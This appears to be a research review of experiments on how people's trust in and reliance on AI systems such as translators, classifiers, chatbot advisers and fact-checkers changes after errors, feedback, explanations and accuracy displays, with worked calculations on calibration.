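The museum experiment by Xiao and colleagues compared three kinds of translation error. Each visitor saw four translations, with errors in the second and third. In one group, the errors were clumsy English that still pointed to the right picture. In another, the errors changed the meaning but left the right picture clear, and in the third, they changed the meaning and pointed to the wrong picture. Visitors learned only whether they had picked the right picture, and they rated their willingness to use the translator again only at the end.

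Visitors rated the clumsy translations as much less believable than correct ones. The misleading translations harmed decisions most, cutting the odds of choosing the right picture to roughly a ninth of the odds with a correct translation. Only visitors with good Spanish avoided this effect. But visitors' confidence in their choices didn't differ significantly between types of error, so they had little sense of when they were being misled.

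Willingness to use the translator again averaged 2.81 out of 5 after clumsy English, 2.90 after errors that led people to the wrong picture and 3.00 after harmless changes of meaning. Clumsy English therefore lowered willingness at least as much as the misleading errors did. This fits the 2018 pilot, where clumsy English also lowered trust in the system most.

These differences are tiny. If individual ratings varied by about one point, which is typical of a five-point scale, the difference between two groups of 150 would have a standard error of about 0.12. Xiao and colleagues report the gap of 0.10 between misleading and harmless errors as significant, but the result needs replicating. The study also had no group that saw only correct translations, and participants didn't rate their willingness beforehand, so it's unclear how much any of the errors lowered it.

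Visitors who saw a harmless change of meaning mostly picked the right picture, learned that they were right, and had no reason to suspect an error. Those who saw a misleading change learned that something had gone wrong. The result therefore doesn't show whether people forgive harmless errors or just don't notice them. With a reference translation, all three groups would find out about the errors, so any remaining difference in trust would be due to the kind of error or the harm it did.

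### Severe errors and late errors

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, tested whether the timing and seriousness of an AI's error affect people's trust in the AI. They asked 364 people to imagine that they were either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children from harmful images on social media. Each person saw an AI classify 14 images. The AI either made no mistakes or raised one false alarm, which came first, last or at a random point. People were not shown the correct answer separately, but they could recognise the false alarm from the image itself. They rated their trust once, after the last image.

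Trust averaged 3.03 out of 5 in the groups assigned to severe errors and 3.27 in those assigned to mild ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. One participant wrote: "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

The severity of an error should affect how cautiously people use the classifier, not how accurate they think it is. But when people are asked how much they trust it, their answer could reflect either one.

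The effect of timing is harder to justify. The classifier got 13 out of 14 images right wherever the error came, and the order shouldn't matter if its accuracy is constant. Order would matter if people thought the classifier might be changing, but nothing in a session of 14 images suggests that. If each result counted for 0.8 times as much as the next one, for example, the record would look 79% accurate with a final error and 99% accurate with an initial one. The late error was also still fresh when people rated their trust, whereas the early one had 13 correct classifications after it. With a single rating at the end, nobody can tell whether the late error caused a more lasting loss of trust or whether trust would have recovered after another 13 images. Several people who saw the error first said their opinion had started low and improved.

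Freel and colleagues conclude that late, severe errors matter in the military setting and much less on social media, but their evidence for that contrast is weak. Compared with seeing no errors, seeing a severe error at the end lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military setting, which was significant, and by 0.55 points on social media, which was not. With 16 groups of about 23 people, the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference between these two effects. The combined effect of severity and timing was also not significant when the researchers left out the groups that saw no errors.

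### Errors on easy tasks

People tend to think less of a system that fails at something they find easy. Anthis and colleagues cite two experiments, one of them by Dreyfuss and Raux, in which people gave lower estimates of a system's accuracy after errors on easy tasks than after errors on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues expected the same result in their own experiment, where half the participants saw the tool fail on the simplest diagrams and half saw it fail on the most complex.

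Bids didn't differ significantly between errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) and errors on hard ones (25 cents). But people's expectations of AI, measured by a questionnaire before and after the task, worsened slightly more after errors on easy diagrams. That difference was significant only on a one-sided test, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction.

One possible explanation is that the questionnaire was about AI in general, with statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity", while the bids were for one tool drawing one diagram. A silly mistake might lower someone's opinion of AI without changing what they would pay for a tool whose record they had just seen. The pattern of errors was also easy to spot, because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty. Someone who has noticed that a tool does badly only on simple diagrams knows when to use it, even if the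 pattern seems strange.

Prior familiarity with AI may also matter. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, five errors on easy diagrams led to lower bids than five errors on hard ones. After seeing the easy errors, this group also bid about 9 cents less than people who read or watched things about AI more often. Anthis and colleagues found this by exploring the data afterwards, so it is more a hypothesis for the next experiment than a result.

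### Experts and people with strong opinions

Experts can often see that an answer is wrong before anyone tells them. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 68 health professionals (59 of them nurses) 21 fictional cases with AI recommendations. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it before learning whether it was correct.

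Participants rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than correct ones on a seven-point scale, though they still accepted half of the wrong ones. In an exploratory analysis, this gap was 0.7 points wider among people with more than ten years of experience. Participants made these judgments without seeing the correct answer. Experts who already doubt a bad answer have less trust in it to lose when they see the correct one. A study that measures trust before and after showing the correct answer could therefore make them look unresponsive when they had noticed the error earlier.

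Revealing the correct answer could affect trust only in later cases, and it seems to have had little effect there. The AI was wrong more than half the time, but average trust declined by only about half a point over the session. In one of the two sets of cases, it didn't decline. This is a rough measure because the cases differed from one position to the next, but the decline was much smaller than the sharp drops among pharmacists.

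These studies can't show whether expertise explains that contrast, or the one between the pharmacists and the people recognising pictures. The pharmacists rated the AI itself after each correct answer was revealed, while the clinicians rated each new recommendation before seeing the correct answer. The pharmacists' ratings changed three to four times as much after errors as those in the picture experiment, on a scale with the same range, but the task and the stakes were also different. To isolate the effect of expertise, an experiment would need to give novices and experts the same task.

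Prior opinions matter most when people can't be sure what the correct answer is. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026), Americans read a false claim that falling gun ownership had brought violent crime in Kentucky to a 50-year low. An AI fact-checker told them that gun ownership hadn't changed. They then rated the fact-checker's reliability without seeing any independent evidence of whether the correction was right.

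In the first of two studies, with 302 people, political stance didn't predict these ratings. In the second, with 1,072 people, the researchers also stated how accurate the fact-checker was. People who were more liberal and more in favour of gun control had more reason to like the false claim, and this time they rated the fact-checker as less reliable. The relationship was about twice as strong when the stated accuracy was 67% as when it was 97%.

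Probability theory predicts a similar pattern even if nobody is punishing the system for telling them something unwelcome, though some people may have been. Suppose someone is 80% sure that the claim is true, and a fact-checker with 70% accuracy calls it false. The chance that the fact-checker is right is then only 37%. For someone who thought the claim had a 20% chance of being true, it is 90%. The two should come away with different opinions of the fact-checker, even if neither cares about gun control. At 97% accuracy, the chances are 89% and 99%, so their opinions should differ much less. Amaddio and colleagues mention this kind of reasoning as a possible explanation of their results.

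A reference answer convinces people that an AI made an error only if they accept the reference as correct. When a machine translation disagrees with a human one, people who trust the human translator will blame the machine. But on a topic like gun crime, people who distrust the source of the "correct" answer can blame the source and keep their opinion of the AI.

### How sharp drops fit with small average changes

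These reactions to errors seem to conflict with the finding that stated beliefs move, on average, about half as far as they should. Part of the conflict disappears because people can under-react to both errors and successes while still reacting more to errors. If someone's trust starts at 80% and moves only half as far as the benchmark, an error still lowers it four times as much as a success raises it.

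The average also includes the many trust reports that didn't change, and Biswas and colleagues found that people were more likely to change their reports after surprising results. Severe errors, confident errors and errors that people have just acted on are hard to ignore, so they may be the ones that lead people to change their reported trust at all. This is a guess, because the experiment placed its errors at random and didn't vary their severity.

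The pharmacists' reactions are still puzzling because they look far too large. Their ratings fell by an average of 15.8 points after an error. If the ratings were estimates of accuracy, starting from 80% with a prior strength of 10, the benchmark fall would average about 2 points over a block of 100 prescriptions, starting at 7 points and shrinking to less than 1 as the evidence built up. Even with a prior strength of 2, it would average less than 3 points. The actual falls did get smaller as the errors accumulated, but only by about 0.4 points each time.

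The ratings can't have been steady estimates of the AI's accuracy. In a block with 79 correct outputs and 21 errors, a rise of 3.0 points after each correct output and a fall of 15.8 after each error would add up to a net loss of about 95 points, nearly the whole scale. Kim and colleagues left out changes more than three standard deviations from the average, and many of those were probably jumps back up after an error. It looks as though some pharmacists were rating the answer they had just seen, marking the AI down when it was wrong and restoring most of its score soon afterwards. Their ratings would then measure output trust, even though the question was about the AI.

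The people recognising pictures reacted more moderately, and their trust ended up higher for more accurate aids. After 40 rounds, it averaged 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. If pharmacists were asked to rate both their trust and the chance that the AI's next identification would be correct, their answers would show whether their expectations had swung by 16 points or hardly moved.

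## What people say and what they do, with and without the correct answer

People follow a good AI adviser more often than a bad one when they see the correct answer after each piece of advice, but follow both about equally often when they don't. The main evidence comes from four experiments that Cameron Jones and colleagues reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). The researchers recorded whether people took the advice and asked them how likely they would be to take it in a real situation, which lets us compare stated trust with reliance.

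### Advisers with good and bad records

In the first two experiments, 251 students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and gave their confidence in each answer. They got only 49% right. Each student then discussed five of the questions in a chat window with an adviser, GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model no longer in service. The researchers told it which answer to argue for.

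In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. It agreed with the student's answer twice and disagreed twice. The fifth conversation covered a question the student had been unsure about. The adviser always disagreed with the student's answer to it, and was right for about half the students. Students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after every conversation, while those in the second never did.

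With feedback, 95% of students adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation if its previous four answers had all been right, 80% if half had been right, and 61% if all had been wrong. Without feedback, students didn't know when the adviser had been wrong, and the figures barely differed, at 90%, 88% and 89%.

The students without feedback rejected many of the adviser's false claims but were no more suspicious of it afterwards. They had been confident about the first four questions, and when the adviser disagreed with them on one of these, the adviser that was always right persuaded them 83% of the time and the one that was always wrong 53% of the time. A similar gap between true and false claims appeared in the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, so students were probably reacting to the arguments.

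Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. If so, their caution was reasonable, because 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence across the experiments were wrong. A disagreement with the adviser was therefore poor evidence against it until people saw the correct answer.

### A randomized comparison

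The first two experiments took place at different times, so the students in them may have differed in ways unrelated to feedback. A third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also made the adviser's task harder. The final question was one the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had conversations, and others saw only a one-line hint naming an answer.

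| Form of advice | Feedback | Followed after four right answers | Followed after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Feedback again changed the result. Without it, the adviser with the bad record persuaded slightly more students than the one with the good record, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

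Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. In a fourth experiment, people sided with an AI adviser in 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, which supports the claim that trust starts high. The claim that trust is lost rather than gained is less convincing, because a good record can't add much when 90% of people already follow an adviser. The third experiment left more room for trust to grow, and there feedback on a good adviser went with a rise from 38% to 67%, about as large as the fall from 48% to 21% for a bad one. With about 50 students in each group, a rise of 29 points is roughly three standard errors.

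Feedback also showed students how often they were right themselves. Each student had confidently got two of the first four questions right and two wrong. The adviser that was always right disagreed only on the questions the student got wrong, and the adviser that was always wrong disagreed only on those the student got right. After four reveals, students had seen their adviser be right in both disagreements or wrong in both, and the final question was another disagreement. Some of the change in reliance may have come from a change in students' confidence in themselves. To separate this from a change in trust in the adviser, researchers could ask students before the final conversation how likely the adviser was to be right and how likely they were to be right themselves.

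The 67% result also shows that past accuracy is a good guide only while a system keeps behaving the same way. Those students had sound reasons to trust the adviser, but it talked them out of a correct answer because the researchers had told it to start arguing for a wrong one.

### Hints and human advisers

In the third experiment, conversations persuaded 42% of students and hints 17%, so the arguments clearly helped. But a good record also made the hints more persuasive, even though they came with no arguments. With feedback, the odds that a student followed the advice were higher after a good record than after a bad one, by a factor of about eight for conversations and about five for hints, but the difference between the two wasn't significant. People may learn whether a source tends to be right without needing to build a relationship with it. On a secondary measure, how far students' confidence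 moved, a good record did help conversations more than hints, but the result was only just significant.

In the fourth experiment, adults recruited online talked either to GPT-5 or to another participant playing the adviser. Everyone who received advice also received feedback. People followed the AI in 90% of final conversations if it had always been right and in 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, not a significant difference.

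People had noticed which human advisers were better. When asked to rate how often the adviser had been wrong, from 1 to 7, they gave humans with a perfect record an average of 2.8 and humans with a mixed record 4.0. The ratings for the AI were similar, at 2.4 and 4.0. But a perfect record raised the AI's reliability rating from 4.0 to 5.4, while it raised the human advisers' rating only from 3.8 to 4.3.

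A likely reason is that the human advisers gave bad explanations. They were ordinary participants who had to defend whichever answer they were assigned, and even when that answer was true, 35% of their conversations contained false statements, compared with about 5% of the AI's. One adviser claimed that Mount Everest was less than a mile tall. Someone who gives absurd reasons for a correct answer may just have been lucky, so their success is weak evidence that they will be right next time. How much trust should rise after seeing that an adviser was right therefore depends partly on the reasons the adviser gave.

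### What the ratings can and cannot show

After the last conversation, participants rated how often the adviser had been wrong and how likely they would be to follow its recommendations in a real situation. The researchers call the second rating reliability. The table shows these ratings alongside what students did in the first two experiments.

| Earlier record | Feedback | Followed in fifth conversation | Reliability (1–7) | Perceived errors (1–7) |
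|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Yes | 95% | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Half right | Yes | 80% | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Always wrong | Yes | 61% | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| Always right | No | 90% | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Half right | No | 88% | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Always wrong | No | 89% | 3.9 | 4.0 |

Without feedback, the differences in reliability ratings weren't significant. Students did report fewer errors for the adviser that had always been right than for the other two, so they had some idea of its quality but didn't act on it.

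With feedback, students' reliability ratings differed by only 0.2 points between an adviser that was always right and one that was right half the time, which is no better than chance on two-choice questions. Their estimates of the advisers' errors differed by 1.6 points, so students could tell the two apart better than the reliability ratings alone suggest.

Some of this compression probably comes from how the researchers collected the ratings. The slider started at 4, which may have kept answers near the middle. Students also gave their ratings after the fifth conversation, in which even the good adviser was wrong for about half of them. Its overall accuracy by then was closer to 90% than 100%, and students with feedback had just learned of the error. People weigh late errors heavily, which may be why the good adviser got a lower reliability rating with feedback than without.

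Nobody can convert a rating of 4.1 into an expected accuracy, so these figures can't show whether students under-reacted relative to the Bayesian benchmark. Students also gave no rating before the first conversation, so the figures can't show how much any one student's trust changed.

People's beliefs can also change without changing what they do. A student who thinks the adviser is 95% likely to be right will follow it, and may still follow it if that estimate drops to 65%. A study that records only yes-or-no choices could therefore miss a large loss of trust. This alone doesn't explain the flat results without feedback, because students' confidence also moved towards the adviser's answer by nearly the same amount in all three groups (46, 43 and 45 points).

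The ratings and the behaviour seem to conflict most for the adviser that students knew had always been wrong. They rated its reliability at 2.5, yet 61% had just taken its advice. This is partly because they gave the rating after learning the answer to the fifth question, but their own uncertainty probably explains more. In the fourth conversation, when they felt confident about the question, only 35% of students who disagreed with this adviser gave in to it. In the fifth, its record was even worse, but students were unsure about the question and relied on it more.

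### Lower trust with the same reliance

People's trust can also fall without any visible change in what they do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 NASA researchers to edit two AI-written drafts about Mars missions, with a chatbot to help check the drafts against four scientific papers. For one draft, the chatbot linked its answers to passages in the papers, as commercial tools do. For the other, an interface called PaperTrail split each answer into claims, marked any that the papers didn't support and listed what the answer had left out.

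PaperTrail made the AI's weaknesses easier to see, although it is not a reference answer. Trust in the AI averaged 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 without it, a significant difference. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft people left alone, on a scale where 1 means no edits. Reliance was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, so people didn't edit the AI's text more even though they trusted it less.

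Lack of time seems to have been one reason. People had about 20 minutes for each draft, and the system was slow. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." Another made no edits and only asked the chatbot a few questions. PaperTrail also took effort to learn, and people rated it as less usable than the ordinary interface.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues also found that trust and reliance correlated at 0.57 with the ordinary interface and 0.06 with PaperTrail, and suggest that PaperTrail may have broken the link between them. That is hard to establish with 26 people, because the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8 with the ordinary interface and from about −0.3 to 0.4 with PaperTrail, and these ranges overlap.

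The amount of editing is a rough measure of reliance. Someone who checks a paragraph, finds it correct and leaves it alone gets the same score as someone who never read it. Correcting one wrong number may matter more than rewriting a page, but it hardly affects the score. This experiment couldn't detect whether PaperTrail led people to make better edits without making more of them.

### Higher trust with more errors accepted

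In another experiment, trust and reliance rose together, and the result was worse. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, had 162 people check 15 facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation by a second AI. Nobody learned the correct answers during the task.

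| Information for checking | Answers accepted | Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1–7) | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 4.1 | 85.7% |
| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | 4.3 | 83.1% |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 5.4 | 80.8% |

The three groups made different mistakes, although their results in the last column are similar. Together, the figures imply that people accepted about 26% of the wrong answers when they had the full article, 19% when they had the paragraphs and 60% when they had the AI explanation. The explanations led people to accept both nearly all the right answers and most of the wrong ones.

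Across all participants, trust in the AI and acceptance of its answers correlated at 0.57. (The PaperTrail figure is the same by coincidence.) People may have accepted more answers because they trusted the AI more, but they rated their trust only at the end, and Irons and colleagues point out that the influence could run the other way. Someone who has just marked 13 of 15 answers as correct will probably think the AI is accurate. If the second AI's explanations persuaded people to accept bad answers, their high trust would be a result of that mistake.

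People can also accept an AI's answer without relying on the AI. Someone who reads the article, finds the fact there and accepts the answer has relied on the article. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) recorded both how often people agreed with an AI and how often they switched to its answer, which helps separate following its advice from agreeing with it anyway. Irons and colleagues couldn't measure switching because nobody in their experiment gave an answer before seeing the AI's.

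If participants had seen the correct answers at the end, those who had accepted 60% of the wrong answers would have learned that the AI was much less accurate than they thought, while those with the full article would have had fewer surprises. How much each group's trust changed would then depend on how well they had been able to check the AI's answers beforehand.

### Trust in the system and confidence in oneself

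When people decide whether to rely on a system, they compare it with the alternative, which is often their own judgement. Biswas and colleagues could examine both, because their participants rated their confidence in themselves and their belief in the simulated AI before deciding whether to hand a question over to it.

Each extra 10 points of belief in the AI raised the odds of handing the question to it by about 21%, while the same increase in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. People with the same opinion of the AI therefore made different choices depending on their self-confidence, and measuring only trust in the AI would not capture this difference.

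These effects are modest. Someone who delegates half the time when they think the AI has a 30% chance of being right would delegate about 76% of the time if they thought it had a 90% chance and their confidence in themselves stayed the same. A person who cared only about getting the most correct answers would go from never delegating to always delegating once they thought the AI was more likely to be right than they were. The effects may be modest partly because many participants left their reported beliefs unchanged after seeing the correct answer. If their actual expectations had changed, the beliefs they reported would be a poor predictor of what they did next.

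The same estimates suggest that a single error should change behaviour only slightly in such an experiment. If the error lowers belief in the AI from 80% to 73%, someone who was delegating half the time would now delegate about 47% of the time. A researcher would need many decisions to detect such a small change, so finding no change in reliance after showing the correct answer once is weak evidence that belief didn't change. The estimate is rough because it mixes changes within each person with differences between people.

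When people reported the same belief in the AI, their odds of delegating to it still varied by task. The odds were more than twice as high for planning a trip as for checking grammar, and more than three times as high for questions about pictures. Biswas and colleagues didn't include self-confidence in that analysis, so people may have delegated grammar less because they felt better at it. They may also have delegated trip planning to avoid the work.

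An older experiment also found signs that people compare an AI system with themselves. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), 1,994 people predicted whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. After each prediction, participants saw a statistical model's prediction and could change their own. Some were told nothing about the model's accuracy, while others learned that it had scored 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% in an earlier test. Halfway through, after 20 predictions, everyone saw their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%. They never saw the correct answers to individual questions.

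People followed the model more often and reported more trust in it when its stated accuracy was higher. This effect shrank but didn't disappear once they had seen the scores shown halfway through. In a follow-up, the stated accuracy hardly mattered after people saw the model score 55%, but it still mattered after they saw it score 100%. In a third experiment, the observed score affected trust regardless of the stated accuracy.

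If people had taken the stated accuracy at face value, 20 predictions should have made almost no difference, because the earlier test covered 500 speed daters. A model that got 95% of those right and then 16 out of 20 has an overall accuracy of 94.4%. But participants knew only that the test had used a large data set, not whether the people in it resembled the ones in front of them, so it was sensible to give extra weight to results on the task at hand. The experiment can't show how much extra weight would have been right.

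Yin and colleagues also looked at how individuals changed after seeing the scores. People seemed to trust the model more if it had outscored them, unless it had done much worse than its stated accuracy. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits the later finding that self-confidence affects delegation. It is also a reason to look at participants' own scores when studying a reveal, since a model score of 80% impresses someone who got 60% but disappoints someone who got 90%.

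Participants' behaviour in this experiment is stronger evidence than their trust ratings. They rated their trust for both halves of the session at the end, so they had to remember how much they had trusted the model before they knew its score. Their decisions to change a prediction were recorded as they made them, so hindsight couldn't alter them.

### When it makes sense to follow a system you distrust

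A person can have a low opinion of a system and still be right to use it. Suppose that acting on a correct answer brings a benefit $G$, acting on a wrong one does harm $L$, and doing nothing brings neither. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, acting on it is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

For a tourist reading a menu, a wrong translation may do about as much harm as a correct one does good, so a translator is worth using if it is right more than 50% of the time. For a drug leaflet, an error may do nine times as much harm as a correct translation does good, which raises the threshold to 90%. Someone who thinks a translator is right 60% of the time should use it for the menu and find another way to read the leaflet, even though they trust it equally in both cases.

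Checking is worthwhile when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the effort. After seeing PaperTrail's warnings, the NASA researchers may have thought the draft was more likely to contain errors. But they were unpaid volunteers with 20 minutes to edit a text that wasn't theirs, so more editing may still not have seemed worth the effort. They might well have behaved differently with a manuscript they were about to publish.

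The 61% of students who followed an adviser that had been wrong four times running are a harder case. Someone who expected it to be right 80% of the time, with a prior strength of 10, should still put its accuracy at 57% after four errors (8/14). These students had little faith in their own answers. By the conversion that Jones and colleagues use, their average confidence amounted to about a 60% chance of being right. If the adviser's errors and the student's are unrelated, the chance that the adviser is right when they disagree is

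$$\frac{0.57 \times 0.40}{0.57 \times 0.40 + 0.43 \times 0.60} \approx 0.47$$

That is close to a 50% chance. The chance would be about 65% with a prior strength of 50, so following the adviser would be the better choice, but about 19% with a prior strength of 2, so following it would be a mistake. Nobody measured prior strength in this experiment, so the 61% could include many sensible decisions. The adviser had also given its reasons, which are themselves evidence if they are good.

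Following the system is a failure of calibration when it depends on a mistaken belief about how accurate the system or the user is. One way to test for this is to reveal the record and see whether people change what they do. In the third experiment, 48% of students without feedback gave up a correct answer on the advice of an adviser that had always been wrong, compared with 21% of students whose feedback told them the adviser's record and their own. Feedback cut reliance on the bad adviser by more than half, and a lack of alternatives can't explain the difference, because both groups could have kept their own answer.

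## What helps trust follow accuracy

Seeing the correct answer may not improve someone's trust if they don't notice that the AI was wrong, don't understand what went wrong, misjudge how often it happens, or know all this and still don't act on it. In their reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues similarly distinguish cases where people's stated beliefs don't change, change too little, or change while their reliance on the AI stays the same. These problems need different remedies, and researchers have tested some much more than others.

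| Remedy | What it should improve | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer after each task | Noticing errors | Tested |
| Explanations, transcripts, arguments for and against, question-and-answer checks | Noticing and understanding errors | Tested, mostly in small experiments |
| Practice with costs and rewards | Understanding errors and acting on them | Tested once, without a control group |
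| Running totals of right and wrong answers | Counting errors | Proposed |
| Prompts to stop and reflect on the results | Counting errors | Proposed |
| Rules for when to accept the AI's answer | Acting | Calculated from existing data |

### Why lower trust is not enough

People can easily mistake general caution for better calibration. Suppose a system gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and users accept 90% of each. After its designers add a warning that AI makes mistakes, users accept only 60% of each.

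| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 63 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 30% |
| Warning | 42 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 30% |

With the warning, users accept nine fewer wrong answers but also 21 fewer right ones, and an answer they accept is just as likely to be wrong as before. Researchers who measured only overall trust might call this a success, because users had accepted too much and now accept less. The warning would help overall only if accepting a wrong answer did more than 2.3 times as much harm as accepting a right one did good. But in that case, users who couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would do even better by rejecting every answer.

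To find out whether people have become better at judging outputs, researchers need to measure how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. The gap between the two rates should widen if calibration has improved. A small change in the gap can also come from people becoming more or less cautious overall, because the gap shrinks to zero as they approach accepting everything or nothing. To test whether trust in a system follows its accuracy, researchers need to compare at least two systems of different accuracy. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, showing the correct answer made people rely more on a good adviser and less on a bad one.

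Highlighting text by the AI's confidence seems to have produced general distrust in one study. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, had 4,927 American adults rate search results on topics such as gun control and inflation. Some AI-generated answers had low-confidence passages highlighted in orange, and some also had high-confidence passages highlighted in green. Both versions lowered trust compared with no highlighting, although adding green made the drop smaller. People rated each answer as a whole, so they may have trusted the green passages more and the orange ones less.

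### Outcome feedback and explanations

Outcome feedback, which tells people how each case turned out, affects reliance more consistently than explanations of how an AI works. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared them in two experiments with 1,511 people in total. Participants estimated the chance that two speed daters would go on a second date, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Some also saw a bar chart of the factors behind the AI's predictions, and some learned after each revision whether the couple had gone on a second date.

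The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far people moved towards the AI as a fraction of the distance between them:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

Someone who starts at 40%, sees the AI predict 80% and moves to 60% has given the AI's prediction a weight of 0.5. Outcome feedback raised this weight by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts raised it by 0.09 to 0.15 standard deviations, and only one of those four estimates was statistically significant.

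Relying more on the AI made people's estimates only slightly more accurate, even though the AI was right about 79% of the time and did better than people on average. In the second experiment, the improvement wasn't significant. One reason is that feedback also led to more extreme reactions. The share of estimates that went past the AI's estimate rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. People often went against the AI after following its advice on one couple and learning that their first guess had been closer. That was a poor reason to go against it, since 30% of couples with a 70% chance of a second date won't have one.

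The main measure of accuracy also makes overshooting look better than it is. Ahn and colleagues used the absolute difference between the estimate and the outcome, counting a date as 1 and no date as 0. If the true chance is 70%, estimating 70% gives an average error of 0.42, while estimating 100% gives 0.30. Participants' pay depended on the squared error, which is lower for the 70% estimate (0.21 against 0.30).

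Newer experiments suggest that explanations help when people can check them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 80 people answered ten logic questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI that was right on six. When people saw only the AI's answer, they agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right, and found the correct answer themselves 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. When they also saw an explanation written by the AI, those figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Even with the explanation, people failed to find the correct answer more than half the time when the AI was wrong.

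On visual puzzles, explanations gave no such benefit. In a separate experiment with 27 people, accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the AI's answer and was 49% after they also saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

The results may have differed because readers can follow a logical argument line by line, while a description of a pattern of shapes is harder to check. But different models also wrote the explanations, GPT-5 for the logic questions and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzles. The comparison on logic questions had only 20 people in each group. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for catching errors and for overall accuracy, so one set is probably a copying mistake.

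Accuracy on the logic questions ranged from 47% to 72.5% across the groups that rated their trust, but their ratings didn't differ significantly. The trust ratings alone would not have shown the benefit of the explanations.

Experience with AI may also help people tell good advice from bad. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people without AI experience who saw text explanations switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% when it was wrong. People with experience switched less often in both cases, but the gap was wider, at 51% and 37%.

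Another approach is to take some of the decisions away from the user. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate a simple rule would have been on the visual puzzles. The rule accepts the AI's answer when its most probable option is far enough ahead of the second, and otherwise keeps the person's. Its accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the people themselves. The researchers applied the rule to answers they had already collected, so it still needs testing on new people and puzzles.

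### Keeping count of errors

Many people don't change their stated belief after seeing a result, perhaps because one result seems too small to matter. A running total could help by showing the combined effect of many results. Biswas and colleagues suggest displaying a line such as "8/10 factual responses verified this session" and stating how many examples it is based on. In their reanalysis, they again suggest cumulative summaries, along with prompts to reflect, but they haven't tested either.

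Suppose someone expects an AI system to be 80% accurate and gives that expectation the same weight as 10 observed answers. If the display shows that 3 of the last 10 answers were right, their estimate should fall to 55% (11/20). Without the display, they would have to reach 55% through ten separate changes, some up and some down, most of them only a few points.

A total of correct answers can also mislead. One right answer out of one looks like a perfect record, and "3 of 10" doesn't mean the system's true accuracy is 30%. A total would also hide differences between tasks. Biswas and colleagues recommend separate indicators for different kinds of task.

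Yin and colleagues found that showing people an AI's score after 20 predictions affected how much they trusted it, even though they never saw the individual answers. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, people who received information about the AI's accuracy misjudged its overall accuracy by 13.8 points on average, compared with 18.4 points for those who didn't. But both groups revised their own beliefs in much the same way when the AI made a recommendation. A running total might therefore help people estimate an AI's accuracy without changing how they respond to its recommendations. A good test would give everyone the same results, show the total to only half of them, and measure both how accurate they think the AI is and how much they rely on it.

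Asking people to correct an AI's errors may distort their count of those errors. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), 153 people reviewed 90 images in which an AI had supposedly marked the human faces. Everyone said whether each result was right. One group also corrected the mistakes by adding or removing boxes, and believed the system would learn from this. The researchers had actually fixed its accuracy in advance, so that it rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%.

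Everyone saw 18 errors, but the people who corrected them trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate, even when the system improved. Both groups had noticed the errors, so the researchers suggest that spending time on them made the errors easier to remember. Correcting errors may also have annoyed people.

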